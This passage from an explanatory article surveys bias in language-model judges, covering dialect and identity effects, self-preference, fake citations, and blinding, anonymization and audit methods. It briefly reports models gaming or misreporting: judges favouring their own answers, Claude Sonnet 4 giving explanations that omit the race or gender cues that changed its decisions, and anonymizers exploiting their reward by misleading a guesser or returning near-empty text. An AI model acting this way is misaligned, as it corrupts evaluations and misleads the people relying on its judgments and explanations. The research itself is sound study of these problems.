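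Nguyen and Tan then searched for the part of Gemma's activations that carried the effect of the name. They copied part of the activations from one applicant to a second, and used a computer to adjust which part to copy so that the decision would match the one Gemma would have made if the second applicant had the first one's name. At the best layer, the decisions matched up to 85% of the time. They called this part the race subspace.

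Finally, the researchers replaced this part of every applicant's activations with its average across races. The qualifications and the name in the prompt stayed the same, but the bias score fell from 13.54 to 5.75. Averaging all the activations in the layer reduced it only to 11.94. Adding an instruction not to discriminate increased it to 19.60.

This is good evidence that what Gemma inferred from a name affected its decisions. It is weaker evidence that this inference was about race, since the search looked for anything about a name that changed the decision, which could include how common the name is or what social class it suggests. After the averaging, Gemma admitted Black applicants slightly more often than White ones (63% against 58%), so the intervention did not simply remove the difference.

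The effect also depended on the prompt. A subspace found with admissions prompts reduced bias in hiring, but when Nguyen and Tan put the same kind of application into a bulleted list, averaging made Gemma reject nearly everyone. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) found that adding realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture, brought back racial and gender gaps of up to 12% in models that had seemed fair in simpler tests.

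### An experiment that would settle the link

An applicant's name is a label, even if it doesn't state a race. To test the claim about text-only judges, a researcher would have to do the same with an identity the model infers from the writing, by keeping the text fixed, changing only the model's internal representation of the author, and measuring the score.

The hard part is finding a representation of the author that is separate from the writing. A probe trained on essays by native and non-native speakers might only detect missing articles. Training it on identical essays with different source labels would be better, because only the stated author differs. The researcher should also check that steering along the probe's direction changes who the model says wrote an unlabelled essay, but not how many grammatical mistakes it says the essay contains.

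The model would then grade each unlabelled essay twice:

effect of the author = score with the author set to "non-native" − score with the author set to "native"

If the effect is clearly negative, the model's picture of the author lowers the mark, because the essay is the same both times.

The same method could separate the causes of a known penalty. Suppose the warehouse applicant's answer scores 7.0 in SAE and 6.4 in AAE. The researcher replaces the author representation for both answers with the same average. If the gap shrinks from 0.6 to 0.2, two-thirds of the penalty came from who the applicant seemed to be. The remaining 0.2 would come directly from the wording, or from something about the author that the intervention missed.

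An experiment on essay scoring shows that a change in the score is not enough by itself. In *Inside the Scorer*, Huang, Wang and Hsieh (2026) studied 25 open models as they scored answers from an English test for Taiwanese students. They had another model rewrite 26 good answers so that each version was worse in one respect, such as grammar or vocabulary. They then used the differences in the models' activations between the good and worse versions to find a direction for each quality.

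Steering along the grammar direction raised the scores of answers with bad grammar, but steering along the vocabulary direction raised them about as much, so the increase doesn't show that the researchers had found how the models judge grammar. Across all the qualities, the matching direction raised scores by only 0.0074 points more than a mismatched one, about 2% of the effect. The direction for an argument's relevance was among the most distinct, but steering along it had no detectable effect on the score.

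A direction for "non-native author" could also just raise or lower scores in general. The researcher would therefore have to compare it with directions for grammar and vocabulary, and with a random direction of the same strength. In one of Huang and colleagues' checks, even random directions lowered scores by about 0.1 points on average.

If the score didn't change, the result would be harder to interpret. Tam points out that information removed at one layer may reappear in later ones, and a model that can still read the essay can infer the author again. The method also requires access to a model's activations. Outside researchers have this access for open models, but the ones that Nguyen and Tan, Tam, and Huang and colleagues steered are all small. Only the developers could run the experiment on closed models such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

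## When the author is another model

Much of the text that model judges read comes from other models. AI developers use judges to rank systems on benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), to select training data, and to supply the rewards in reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce high-scoring answers. A judge that favours its own answers could therefore distort both rankings and the training of new models. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, warn of a feedback loop in which models get better at satisfying their own preferences rather than at the task.

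Evaluators usually remove the competing models' names, as Karpathy's LLM Council does. This works only if the text doesn't reveal which model wrote it. Models are convenient authors to study because researchers can hold the topic constant by collecting thousands of answers to the same questions from each one. They can then use the same models as judges.

### Models have recognizable styles

For *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected 11,000 answers from each of five chatbots: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. They trained a classifier on 10,000 answers per chatbot and tested it on the rest. It identified the right chatbot 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. The researchers themselves did much worse, choosing correctly between two models only 60–70% of the time, according to Carnegie Mellon University's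 *CMU Study Shows Large Language Models Have Distinctive Styles*.

Some of the clues are superficial. GPT-4o often wrote "certainly" and "such as", while Claude preferred "according to" and "based on". When the researchers replaced every word with "xxx", leaving only formatting such as headings, lists and bold type, a classifier was still right 73.1% of the time.

Other clues survive rewriting. The researchers had another model reword the answers, translate them into Chinese or summarize each one in a paragraph. They then trained a new classifier on each version. Accuracy was 91.4% for the reworded answers, 91.8% for the translations and 58.1% for the summaries. A summary keeps little of the original wording, so the chatbots probably differ in what they say as well as how they say it.

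These classifiers show only that the information is present, as do the probes that predict an author's party from a model's activations. The classifiers learned from thousands of labelled examples, which a judge doesn't have.

### Measuring self-preference

A judge that prefers its own answers may simply have written the best ones. Self-preference is the part of the preference that quality does not explain:

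self-preference = judge's average score for its own answers − its average score for equally good answers by others

Researchers use human graders or objective tests, such as whether a program runs correctly, to determine which answers are equally good. If two models' answers differ in quality, they can subtract that difference from the gap between the judge's scores. Suppose human graders give model A's answers an average of 7.4 out of 10 and model B's 6.8. Model A, acting as judge, gives its own answers 8.3 and model B's 7.1. Its lead has grown from 0.6 points to 1.2, so its self-preference is 0.6 points. The judge also scored model B 0.3 points higher than the human graders did, which is leniency and doesn't count as self-preference.

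Human grades are expensive, so some researchers keep the answer fixed and change the judge. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 medical questions that doctors had asked. Each model then ranked all eight anonymous answers to every question from best to worst. For each answer, the researchers calculated:

answer rank bias = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the model that wrote it

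All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 places on average. GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest bias, at 2.94 places. The published figures imply that it ranked its own answers at about 1.7 on average, while the other judges ranked them at about 4.7. Claude Opus 5's bias of 0.97 places was close to the largest it could have had, because the other judges already ranked its answers about second.

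GPT-5.6 Sol may be right to rank its own answers highly, and the other judges may be wrong about medicine. The doctors checking the answers have not finished, so we don't yet know. But all eight models can't be right about their own answers. On average, they ranked them above 65% of the competing answers. If every model gave the same correct ranking, that average would be 50%, because each win for one model is a loss for another.

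Comparing scores instead of ranks can be misleading. GPT-5.6 Terra ranked its own answers above 94% of the competing answers, even though it scored them 0.75 points lower than the other judges did on a five-point scale. It was a strict judge overall, but it was stricter with other models' answers than with its own.

Hiding the models' names did not prevent the bias. When Ansari and colleagues revealed the names on 200 of the questions, the average bias fell from 1.24 places to 1.15.

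### Does a judge recognize its own writing?

Early evidence that models favour writing they recognize as their own comes from Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), who studied summaries of news articles. GPT-4 could reliably distinguish its own text from human writing, and models that were better at recognizing their own summaries also favoured them more. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025) found a similar link, with a correlation of 0.63, in cases where the judge should not have preferred its own answer.

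Models that recognize their own text may also prefer it simply because, when asked which text is theirs, they pick the one they prefer. St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, found that models tend to identify the better of two texts as their own. The models were nearly always right when the other author was a much weaker model, and did worse than chance when it was a stronger one. A model that picks the text it prefers will show a correlation between recognition and preference even if it can't recognize its own style.

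This habit doesn't explain all of the models' success. St. Amand and colleagues estimated that, when choosing between two texts, 21 of 23 models and settings would be more than 50% accurate against an equally capable author. When they showed one text at a time, accuracy was closer to chance. Differences like this help explain why earlier researchers disagreed about whether models can recognize their own writing.

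St. Amand and colleagues also tried to change recognition directly by training three small open models to identify their own text. They then had the models rank answers to the 805 instructions in the AlpacaEval benchmark. After the most effective training, GPT-OSS 20B ranked its own answers 0.76 places higher than before, and Qwen 3.0 30B ranked its own 0.45 places higher. Llama 3.1 8B ranked its own answers lower after five of the seven kinds of training. When the researchers instead trained GPT-OSS to label Qwen's text as its own, it ranked Qwen's answers 1.14 places higher.

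This is better evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed which text the models treated as their own, and the models' rankings mostly changed to match. But the training may also have taught the models to choose a certain kind of text, whatever the question. The effect was largest when the training task, like the ranking, involved comparing texts, which fits that explanation too.

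### Votes for a wrong answer

*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) argues that much of what researchers have measured as self-preference is uncertainty. Suppose a model gets a mathematics problem wrong and must then choose between its own answer and a correct one. If it can't solve the problem, it may choose at random and pick its own answer half the time. Earlier researchers would have counted all of those picks as self-preference.

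Roytburg and colleagues therefore added a control. They replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question, and compared the two votes:

excess = P(vote for its own inferior answer) − P(vote for another model's inferior answer)

In the example with random choices, both probabilities are 50% and the excess is zero. The researchers reran four earlier studies with this control, using 37,448 comparisons, and only 10.4% of the measured self-preference remained. In the test with news summaries, GPT-4 voted for its own inferior summaries 47–49% of the time, but it was about 20 percentage points less likely to vote for them than for other models' inferior summaries.

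The 10.4% is an average of results that vary widely. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Llama 3.3 70B voted for its own wrong answers 65.4% of the time, 23.3 percentage points more often than it voted for other models' wrong answers. This gap was generally larger for larger models. Most of the models in this study are older and weaker than those tested by Ansari and colleagues.

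Uncertainty also can't explain the medical rankings. A judge that ranked answers at random would place its own in the middle of the list on average, which would raise a weak model's answers but lower a strong one's. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers first almost every time.

### Shared mistakes and shared taste

A judge can also favour its own answers because the same model wrote and judged them with the same abilities and the same idea of a good answer. Pombal and colleagues tested judges on rules that a computer can check, such as whether an answer contains no commas. They looked only at cases where an answer had broken the rule, and calculated how often the judge wrongly passed it:

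bias ratio = wrong passes for its own answers / wrong passes for unrelated models' answers

The ratio compares two rates, so a judge that passes 15% of its own failed answers and 10% of those by unrelated models has a ratio of 1.5. On IFEval, a test of following instructions, 11 of the 12 judges had a ratio above 1, but the difference was statistically significant for only two. On programming problems, most judges had a ratio significantly above 1, and GPT-5's was about 20.

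GPT-5 could produce this result without recognizing or favouring its own code. It judged 97% of the programming tests correctly, so it rarely passed other models' faulty code. But if it misunderstands a problem, it will write a faulty program and may then approve it because of the same misunderstanding.

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* tries to remove writing style altogether by having models select story elements instead of writing. Ten models each chose 20 elements from a list of 200, and repeated the task 30 times. A simple program could identify the model from its choices 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. The same models then scored the anonymous selections on a seven-point scale.

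Seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average scores. The average self-preference was 0.003 points after the researchers accounted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, and left out two judges that gave nearly everything similar scores. This suggests that self-preference depends largely on the writing, and shows that an identifiable author is not enough to produce it.

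Labeling a selection "your own" instead of crediting another language model raised its score by 0.3 to 0.6 points. In the medical rankings, by contrast, revealing names slightly weakened the bias. This may be because those labels were product names, which a model might not identify as its own, whereas "your own" states authorship explicitly.

### Familiar text and related models

Another explanation is that judges prefer familiar text. A language model tends to give higher probabilities to text that resembles what it would have written. A judge that prefers predictable text will therefore favour its own answers, even without recognizing them. It will also favour answers from related models, whose styles are harder to tell apart. Sun and colleagues' classifier was only 59.8% accurate at distinguishing four sizes of Qwen 2.5, compared with 25% for guessing.

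*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested this with four families of open models: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. The judges compared answers from two families at a time, in both orders, but never judged their own answers. An obvious measure of family bias compares a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others. On this measure, Qwen appeared to have a bias of 16 percentage points and Yi almost none.

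This comparison overstates Qwen's bias, because Qwen's answers were the best and judges from every family tended to prefer them. Awuni and colleagues therefore compared how much different judges supported the same family's answers. Qwen's answers received 62.0% support from the Qwen judge and 54.4% from the others, a bias of 7.6 points. Yi's bias was also 7.6 points, with 49.7% support from its own judge and 42.1% from the others. Across the four families, the bias ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 points and averaged 6.7.

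The judges also predicted their own family's answers much better, typically giving each word or part of a word a probability of about 50%, compared with 25% for other families' answers. When the researchers accounted for predictability, the estimated effect of a shared family fell by 61%. This doesn't prove that familiarity causes the preference, because something else about an answer could make it both more predictable and more highly rated by the judge. A direct test would vary how predictable answers are without changing their quality.

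A judge's preference for familiar text can disadvantage some authors even if the judge doesn't infer who they are, just as a direct reaction to dialect can. This preference could also affect human authors, if a judge scores their writing higher when it resembles the judge's own.

### Fabricated citations

Even an anonymous author can gain authority by citing sources. In *Justice or Prejudice?*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether citations sway model judges as part of CALM, a framework that measures twelve biases. For 150 pairs of answers, they had a model invent a citation and added it to one answer in each pair. In one example, they added a made-up textbook called *Understanding Basic Arithmetic* to the weaker of two answers to a mathematics question.

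The researchers recorded how often the judge's verdict stayed the same. Judges sometimes change their verdicts when they repeat the same comparison, so the table includes that rate too. The last column comes from a separate test, in which the researchers told the judge in the prompt that one answer's author belonged to a group such as women or refugees.

| Verdicts that stayed the same | Repeat without changes | With a fake citation | With a stated identity |
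|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 90.6% | 66.2% | 67.9% |
| GPT-4o | 92.5% | 78.7% | 81.4% |
| Qwen2 | 90.4% | 77.9% | 82.6% |
| GLM-4 | 88.4% | 79.6% | 78.8% |
| Claude 3.5 | 91.5% | 86.5% | 91.4% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 85.6% | 84.6% | 85.5% |

Fake citations had a large effect on ChatGPT and almost none on GPT-4-Turbo, whose verdicts changed about as often without them. Ye and colleagues counted changes in either direction, so their rates don't show how many verdicts moved towards the answer with the citation. However, they report that some judges gave the citation as a reason for preferring an answer. Fake books and quotations influenced the judges more than fake web addresses did.

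A real citation can be evidence that an answer is right, but these judges could not look up the sources, and an author can easily make an invented book sound authoritative. All six judges date from 2024 or earlier, so current models may be harder to fool.

### What this means for rankings

Even a small self-preference can change a ranking when models' scores are close. In a 2026 snapshot of the top ten models on AlpacaEval, the median gap between neighbours was 1.09 percentage points, and only one of the nine gaps was larger than the 6.7-point family bias that Awuni and colleagues found. This comparison is rough because the two figures measure different things. On HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations, Pombal and colleagues found that self-preference distorted models' scores by up to 10 points. GPT-5 rated itself about 4 points higher than a panel of five judges did.

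Medical benchmarks may be especially vulnerable to this bias. Ansari and colleagues cite a review that found OpenAI's models are the most common judges in medical AI research, and the two OpenAI models in their own test had the largest biases.

The simplest remedy is to choose a judge from a model family that is not being evaluated. When that isn't possible, a panel of judges reduces the bias. Averaging the eight medical judges' rankings cuts the advantage GPT-5.6 Sol gets from its own ranking from nearly three places to about 0.37 (2.94 / 8). The other models also benefit from their own rankings, but not equally, so a small distortion remains. Pombal and colleagues likewise found that a majority vote among judges from five families reduced self-preference without eliminating it. Including accurate judges helped more than including judges from different families.

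The choice of judges still matters in a panel. Awuni and colleagues compared a panel of judges from four model families with panels in which one judge shared a family with one of the two competitors, and 18.5% of the outcomes changed. They also found that judges reversed their verdicts in 55.4% of comparisons when the answers appeared in the opposite order, so a panel should judge every pair in both orders.

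Developers can also correct individual judges. In *UDA*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that ten judges rated their own answers anywhere from 38% lower to 90% higher than the other judges did. The researchers trained a small program to adjust each judge's verdicts towards the average of all ten. On 100 new questions, this raised the average correlation with human rankings from 0.65 to 0.81.

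Averaging works because different judges favour different authors. It can't remove a preference that all the judges share, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. In the medical test, for example, doubling an answer's length was associated with a rank 1.31 places higher, slightly more than the average gain from self-preference. Some of the longer answers were probably more complete, but if judges also reward length for its own sake, adding judges to the panel won't help models that write short answers.

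## What blinding a text can and cannot achieve

Adding judges to a panel doesn't correct a bias they all share, so people who run model judges also try to keep the author's identity from affecting the score. They can change the text, the instructions or the model. Each change can leave identity cues in place, and some also remove evidence the judge needs.

### Removing names and other details

Removing an author's name and institution takes almost no effort and prevents a model from reacting directly to them. In the peer-review experiment by Macharla Vasu and colleagues, the rank of an author's institution changed how often Gemini reversed its decisions by six or seven percentage points, and how often QwQ 32B did so by four or five. A conference that hides the institution avoids such differences, at least for authors whom the model can't identify from the paper itself.

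Other details can reveal nearly as much as a name. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) had a model write 100 nameless résumés for real job advertisements in Singapore. They then added languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies associated with men or women from four ethnic groups. One version might mention Tamil and classical Indian dance, and another Mandarin and building computers. The qualifications stayed the same. Models asked to guess the applicant's background reached F1 scores of at least 0.92 for ethnicity and 0.91 for gender.

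When 18 models judged the résumés, they generally favoured Chinese and Caucasian applicants over Malay and Indian ones. The gap between the most and least successful of the eight groups averaged six to seven percentage points. Tan and colleagues deliberately chose stereotypical details, so the gap shows how models react to strong cues and may be smaller for real applicants.

Deleting only the list of languages from a résumé may not hide the applicant's ethnicity. Gemini 3 Flash's F1 score for ethnicity fell from about 0.97 to 0.13 when the researchers removed the languages, but they had already removed the activities, volunteering and hobbies. A résumé that mentions volunteering at a mosque would probably still reveal the applicant's background without any mention of Malay. The model inferred gender from several weaker clues. With only the languages left, it did no better than with no clues,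 but its score rose to 0.77 with activities, 0.86 with volunteering and 0.98 with hobbies.

An employer could delete all four sections, but membership of a robotics club may be relevant to an engineering job. Education is even harder to remove, because few employers would want to hide where an applicant studied. Yet *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* found that models favoured applicants who belonged to alumni networks at Howard or Morehouse, two historically Black colleges, over those from Georgetown or Emory.

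### Telling the judge to ignore the author

Telling a model to ignore the author leaves the text intact, but the model then has to work out what it would have answered without information about the author. Christian and Mazor (2026) tested whether models can do this in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*. They wrote 65 yes-or-no decisions about a person, such as whether to approve a loan. Eight versions of each decision stated the person's race and gender, and a blinded version stated neither.

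The researchers measured each answer in log-odds, the natural logarithm of P(yes) / P(no). A value of 0 means the model gives "yes" and "no" equal probability, and 1.34 means it gives "yes" a probability of about 79%. They then calculated the average distance between the answers and the model's answer to the blinded version.

| Average distance from the blinded answer (log-odds) | Qwen 2.5 7B | GPT-4.1 |
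|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Do not discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Answer as if you didn't know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Consider only a redacted copy, shown after the original | 3.81 | 7.25 |

Every instruction moved the answers further from the blinded ones. Discrimination doesn't explain all of this shift, because an instruction that makes a model equally more generous to everyone also increases the distance, and Qwen did become more likely to answer "yes" after the first three instructions. Those instructions somewhat reduced the average differences between groups, although both models still favoured Black people. But the effect on a single decision was unpredictable. In one scholarship decision, GPT-4.1 favoured men by default and women when told to answer as if it didn't know the applicant's gender.

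Christian and Mazor's solution is to give each model a tool for sending a redacted prompt to a fresh copy of itself that has never seen the removed information. The models used the tool in at most 35% of cases, even when told to ignore race and gender or to answer as if they didn't know them. When told to ignore race and gender, GPT-4.1 also left gendered pronouns in a third of the prompts it sent. A developer can avoid both problems by redacting every prompt before the judge sees it. This works well for a stated race or gender, which the developer can delete, but if the cue is the applicant's dialect, the fresh copy still has to read it.

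Instructions against bias can also work in a test and fail in use. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* found that realistic details brought back gaps even though every prompt included such an instruction. Adding a description of the company Meta, for example, increased Mistral Small 24B's racial gap from 2% to 11%, in favour of Black applicants. Asking three leading models to reason before deciding removed their gap, but it returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

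Claude Sonnet 4 changed its decision on 63 résumés when only the applicant's apparent race or gender changed, and none of its explanations mentioned either. When models in the Singapore study were asked for explanations, the average gap between groups grew slightly, from about 6.4 to 7.2 percentage points, though some models improved.

Editing the model's activations worked better. The researchers found directions associated with race and gender, as in the steering experiments, and moved every applicant to the midpoint between the groups along each direction. This reduced the gaps in open models to less than 2.5%. It also reduced the gap between applicants from different colleges, although the researchers had found the directions using separate prompts that didn't involve colleges. The models had therefore probably inferred race from the college, and this had affected their decisions. The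 result doesn't show that the method would work for dialect, because a college is a fact in a résumé and not a habit of writing. Most models performed only slightly worse after the edit, but Gemma 3 12B's score on a general knowledge test fell by 3.7 points.

### A fixed rubric

A rubric lists criteria with a scale for each. If a teacher fixes the rubric before the model reads any essays, the model can't grade one student on originality and another on spelling. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) cites evidence that fixing the rubric makes judges more consistent without any training. But a consistent judge can still mark down every AAE answer by the same amount.

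A rubric should help most when its criteria are easy to check. An impression of the author can more easily sway a judgment of "argues persuasively" than of "names two causes of the war". The grading experiment by Jadhav and colleagues is consistent with this, since style lowered essay scores by a point or more but had almost no effect in mathematics and programming. However, a narrow rubric gives no credit for a good point that whoever wrote it didn't expect. The survey also reports that detailed rubrics improve judgments of reasoning tasks but make judgments of code worse when they include irrelevant criteria.

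Rubrics also introduce errors unrelated to the author. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that reordering a rubric's options changed the top-ranked candidate for 15% to 41% of prompts. According to *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026), a judge's verdict on one criterion also depends on which other criteria it scores at the same time. If a grader scores grammar and historical accuracy together, its assessment of the grammar may affect the accuracy score. Scoring each criterion in a separate request would prevent this, but a six-criterion rubric would cost about six times as much to apply. None of these studies tested whether a rubric reduces bias against authors.

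### Scoring texts one at a time

Kondapally and colleagues found that rating texts side by side generally increased the dialect gap, so scoring each text separately is an obvious precaution. It also prevents the judge from favouring whichever text it reads first. But it may not help with cues other than dialect. In the Singapore study, the gap between groups was about the same whether the models compared pairs of résumés or scored each one from 1 to 100. The two gaps aren't strictly comparable, because the first is a difference in the share of comparisons won and the second is a difference in how often a group reached the top score for a job.

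An employer who scores applicants separately but interviews only those with the highest score is still comparing them. In Tan and colleagues' experiment, all 41 résumés for each job had the same qualifications, so a judge that considered only qualifications would have given them all the same score. Instead, on average, each group had a top-scoring résumé for only about 30% of the jobs. Most of this shortfall affected every group and was not ethnic bias, but it shows how a difference of a point or two can exclude an applicant. Interviewing everyone within a few points of the top score would make such differences matter less but require more interviews.

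### Rewriting a text to hide its author

Staab and colleagues, who had shown that GPT-4 could infer personal attributes from Reddit comments, proposed a defence in *Large Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers* (2024). One model guesses the author's attributes, and a second rewrites the passages that revealed them. The two steps repeat until the first model can no longer guess the attributes or a fixed number of rounds has passed. If someone writes "I was 9 when the first iPhone was released. Now I am 25", removing only one of the two ages doesn't hide the writer's age, because a reader can work it out from the other.

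On comments from 426 Reddit profiles, the method reduced GPT-4's accuracy from 86.7% to 45.3% after three rounds and 41.6% after five. Microsoft's commercial redaction tool, which blanks out names, places and similar details, reduced it only to 66.3%. GPT-4 hid less in five rounds without the guesses than in two rounds with them.

Broad facts were the hardest to hide. After three rounds, GPT-4 could name the author's city in 1.3% of cases but the country in 46.1%. This is a serious limitation for blind judging, because a judge that knows only the author's country can still be biased against foreigners.

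Each round of rewriting also lost some of the content. People who compared the rewritten texts with the originals rated how well the meaning was preserved at 0.79 out of 1 after one round and 0.67 after three.

Later researchers have tried to anonymize texts while losing less of their content. In *You Only Anonymize What Is Not Intent-Relevant*, Shen, Xu and colleagues (2026) first have a model identify the purpose of a text. The model then keeps the personal details the purpose requires and removes or generalizes others. They tested this method and older ones on Reddit texts.

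| Method | Average accuracy on eight attributes | Accuracy on gender | Meaning preserved (rated by a model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 65.0% | 89.0% | 1.00 |
| Paraphrasing | 61.4% | 85.6% | 0.94 |
| Microsoft's redaction tool | 41.1% | 78.7% | 0.79 |
| Repeated guessing and rewriting | 36.5% | 74.8% | 0.83 |
| Shen and colleagues' method | 35.3% | 73.2% | 0.96 |

Their method hides about as much as repeatedly guessing and rewriting does, but it preserves more of the meaning. The model still identified gender correctly in 73.2% of cases, and its accuracy on income did not fall. But if most of the writers were men, always answering "male" might be right almost as often, so some of the remaining accuracy may not come from the texts.

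Keeping the details that serve a text's purpose makes sense for a job application, because an anonymizer that hid the applicant's occupation would delete the experience the employer wants to assess. Stricter methods can remove much more. Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh (2026), in *GRASP*, trained a small model to anonymize texts and found that it learned to return almost nothing, since a nearly empty text reveals nothing. They had to require rewrites to be between half and twice the original length. *Look Twice before You Leap* (2025) warns that repeated rewriting also tends to destroy content when a small model does it on the user's own computer. A school that doesn't want to send pupils' essays to an outside company may have only such a model.

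### Giving every text the same style

A school or employer could also have one model rewrite every text in the same style while keeping all the facts. The table suggests that this does little to hide most attributes, since paraphrasing reduced average accuracy by less than four percentage points. Reddit users reveal much about themselves through the subjects they write about, and a paraphrase keeps those subjects.

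Paraphrasing is more useful when the author's wording is the main clue. It greatly reduced how often models recognized peer reviewers in tests by Desai and colleagues, but it did less to hide well-known writers. Claude Opus 5.5 identified the author in 32 of 34 stories by writers very familiar to it, and in an average of 27.5 after another model rewrote the stories to disguise their style.

Giving texts the same style can also make a different bias more important. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* studied judges that had to choose between their own wrong answer to a reading question and another model's correct one. Replacing just two words in the judge's answer with synonyms made the judge less likely to recognize the answer as its own and less likely to choose it. Human raters found the edited answers just as good, so a loss of quality is unlikely to explain the change.

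The researchers then had the judge rewrite the other model's answer in its own style. They expected self-preference to fall again, but it increased. They attribute this to the judge choosing the answer it agrees with when it can no longer distinguish the answers by style. Similarly, rewriting a conservative's and a progressive's essays in the same style would remove differences in vocabulary, but a model that prefers one of the two conclusions could still prefer the essay that reaches it.

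Rewriting may also be most likely to distort the answers of the people it is supposed to protect. A model has little to change in an answer that is already in SAE. In the warehouse applicant's AAE answer, it has to interpret "we be finished by nine", and if it writes "we are finished by nine", the answer no longer makes clear that this is what usually happens. All applicants would also sound like the model, so an employer couldn't assess how they write.

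### Fine-tuning on matched pairs

Developers can leave the text unchanged and train the judge to give both versions of a matched pair the same score. Kondapally and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to give both the SAE and AAE versions of a tweet the trait scores it had given the SAE version when rating it separately. They used 80% of their 2,019 pairs for training and the rest for choosing settings and testing.

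When the model rated single tweets, the gap between dialects shrank for half of the twelve traits but grew for others. The paper is inconsistent about which traits improved. Its results section reports smaller gaps for laziness, unsophistication and incoherence, and larger gaps for intelligence, articulation and sophistication, but its introduction lists the last three among the improvements.

The results were less reliable when the model rated tweets side by side. The gap fell for determination, sophistication, rudeness and aggression but grew for the other eight traits, including intelligence and articulation. This may be because the model had learned from tweets rated separately, so it had not been trained to treat two versions equally when shown both.

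Kondapally and colleagues also tried asking the original model to rate fairly. This sometimes worked better than fine-tuning, including in side-by-side rating, but the results depended on the wording of the request and varied between runs.

The method also treats the score of the SAE version as correct, even if that score is too generous. It assumes that the two versions have the same meaning. If they don't, as with some of the hedged and confident interview answers, the judge learns to ignore a difference that may matter. Kondapally and colleagues trained the model to rate personality traits, so nobody knows whether the same training would make it grade essays more fairly.

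### A matched-pair audit

Since no remedy works everywhere, anyone who uses a model judge should test it on their own task. Jadhav and colleagues recommend that schools run such tests before adopting automated graders. The simplest test is a matched-pair audit, in which the judge scores two versions of each text.

Suppose an employer has 200 answers, each in an SAE and an AAE version, and a model scores every version from 0 to 10. The SAE versions score 0.15 points higher on average, and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.8. The uncertainty of the average is:

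standard error = 0.8 / √200 ≈ 0.057

95% interval = 0.15 ± 1.96 × 0.057 ≈ 0.04 to 0.26

The interval excludes zero, so the judge probably does favour SAE, although by an amount that seems too small to matter. Whether it matters depends on how many decisions it changes. Suppose that applicants need a score of 6 to get an interview, that this is close to the average score, and that about 60 of the 200 answers score within half a point of it. If the scores and the differences follow bell curves, we would expect roughly these results:

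| | AAE version passes | AAE version fails |
|---|---|---|
| SAE version passes | 81 | 24 |
| SAE version fails | 15 | 80 |

The dialect changes the decision for 39 of the 200 answers. Most of these changes cancel out, but 105 of the SAE versions pass and only 96 of the AAE versions. There is a simple way to estimate this difference:

net change ≈ answers per point near the cut-off × average shift = 60 × 0.15 = 9

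A shift of 0.15 points matters only to applicants near the cut-off, but most selection processes have many of them. The effect is proportionally larger when an employer is more selective. If only the top tenth get an interview, there are about 26 answers per point near the cut-off, so the shift makes a net difference of about four interviews. Only about 20 applicants pass, so roughly 22 of the SAE versions get an interview and 18 of the AAE versions, which is almost a fifth fewer.

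The employer should also score the SAE versions a second time to see how many decisions change when the text does not. If 30 do, most of the 39 changes are random variation, and only the imbalance between 24 and 15 suggests bias. That imbalance is weaker evidence than the average difference, because one at least this large would occur about one time in five if changes in both directions were equally likely. Showing that the bias affects decisions would therefore take more than 200 answers.

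An audit needs enough texts from every group it reports on. *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* criticizes an earlier study in which some combinations of first language and proficiency level had only four essays. With four pairs and the same standard deviation as above, the 95% interval would extend more than a point in each direction. The audit also depends on both versions in each pair saying the same thing, which people who don't know its purpose should check.

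### The leak test

A matched-pair audit measures whether the judge reacts to particular cues. To check whether identity cues remain after blinding, the employer runs a leak test, asking a model to guess each author's group from the blinded texts and comparing its accuracy with chance.

Suppose the 200 authors are split evenly between two groups. Random guessing would be right about 100 times, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 7, so anything from 86 to 114 is consistent with chance. The blinding has clearly failed to hide the group if the model is right 150 times, but the texts pass if it is right 104 times. A pass is reassuring because a judge that can't identify an author's group is less likely to treat that group differently.

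A near-chance result doesn't prove that blinding worked, partly because the test is imprecise. If a model guesses correctly for 104 of 200 authors, its true accuracy could still be as high as about 59%. The average could also be near chance even if a few texts clearly identify their authors' group. If ten authors mention their church or their wife and the other 190 reveal nothing, the model would get about 105 right, and the judge could still be biased against those ten.

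A stronger model may also infer what a weaker one could not. Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh originally rewarded their anonymizer only when a guesser was wrong. The anonymizer learned to keep the revealing detail and reword it just enough to mislead that guesser, and a stronger model could still recover the information. They solved this by penalizing the anonymizer whenever the guesser was confident, even if the guess was wrong. A leak test should therefore use a guesser that is at least as capable as the judge and is not the model the anonymizer was trained against.

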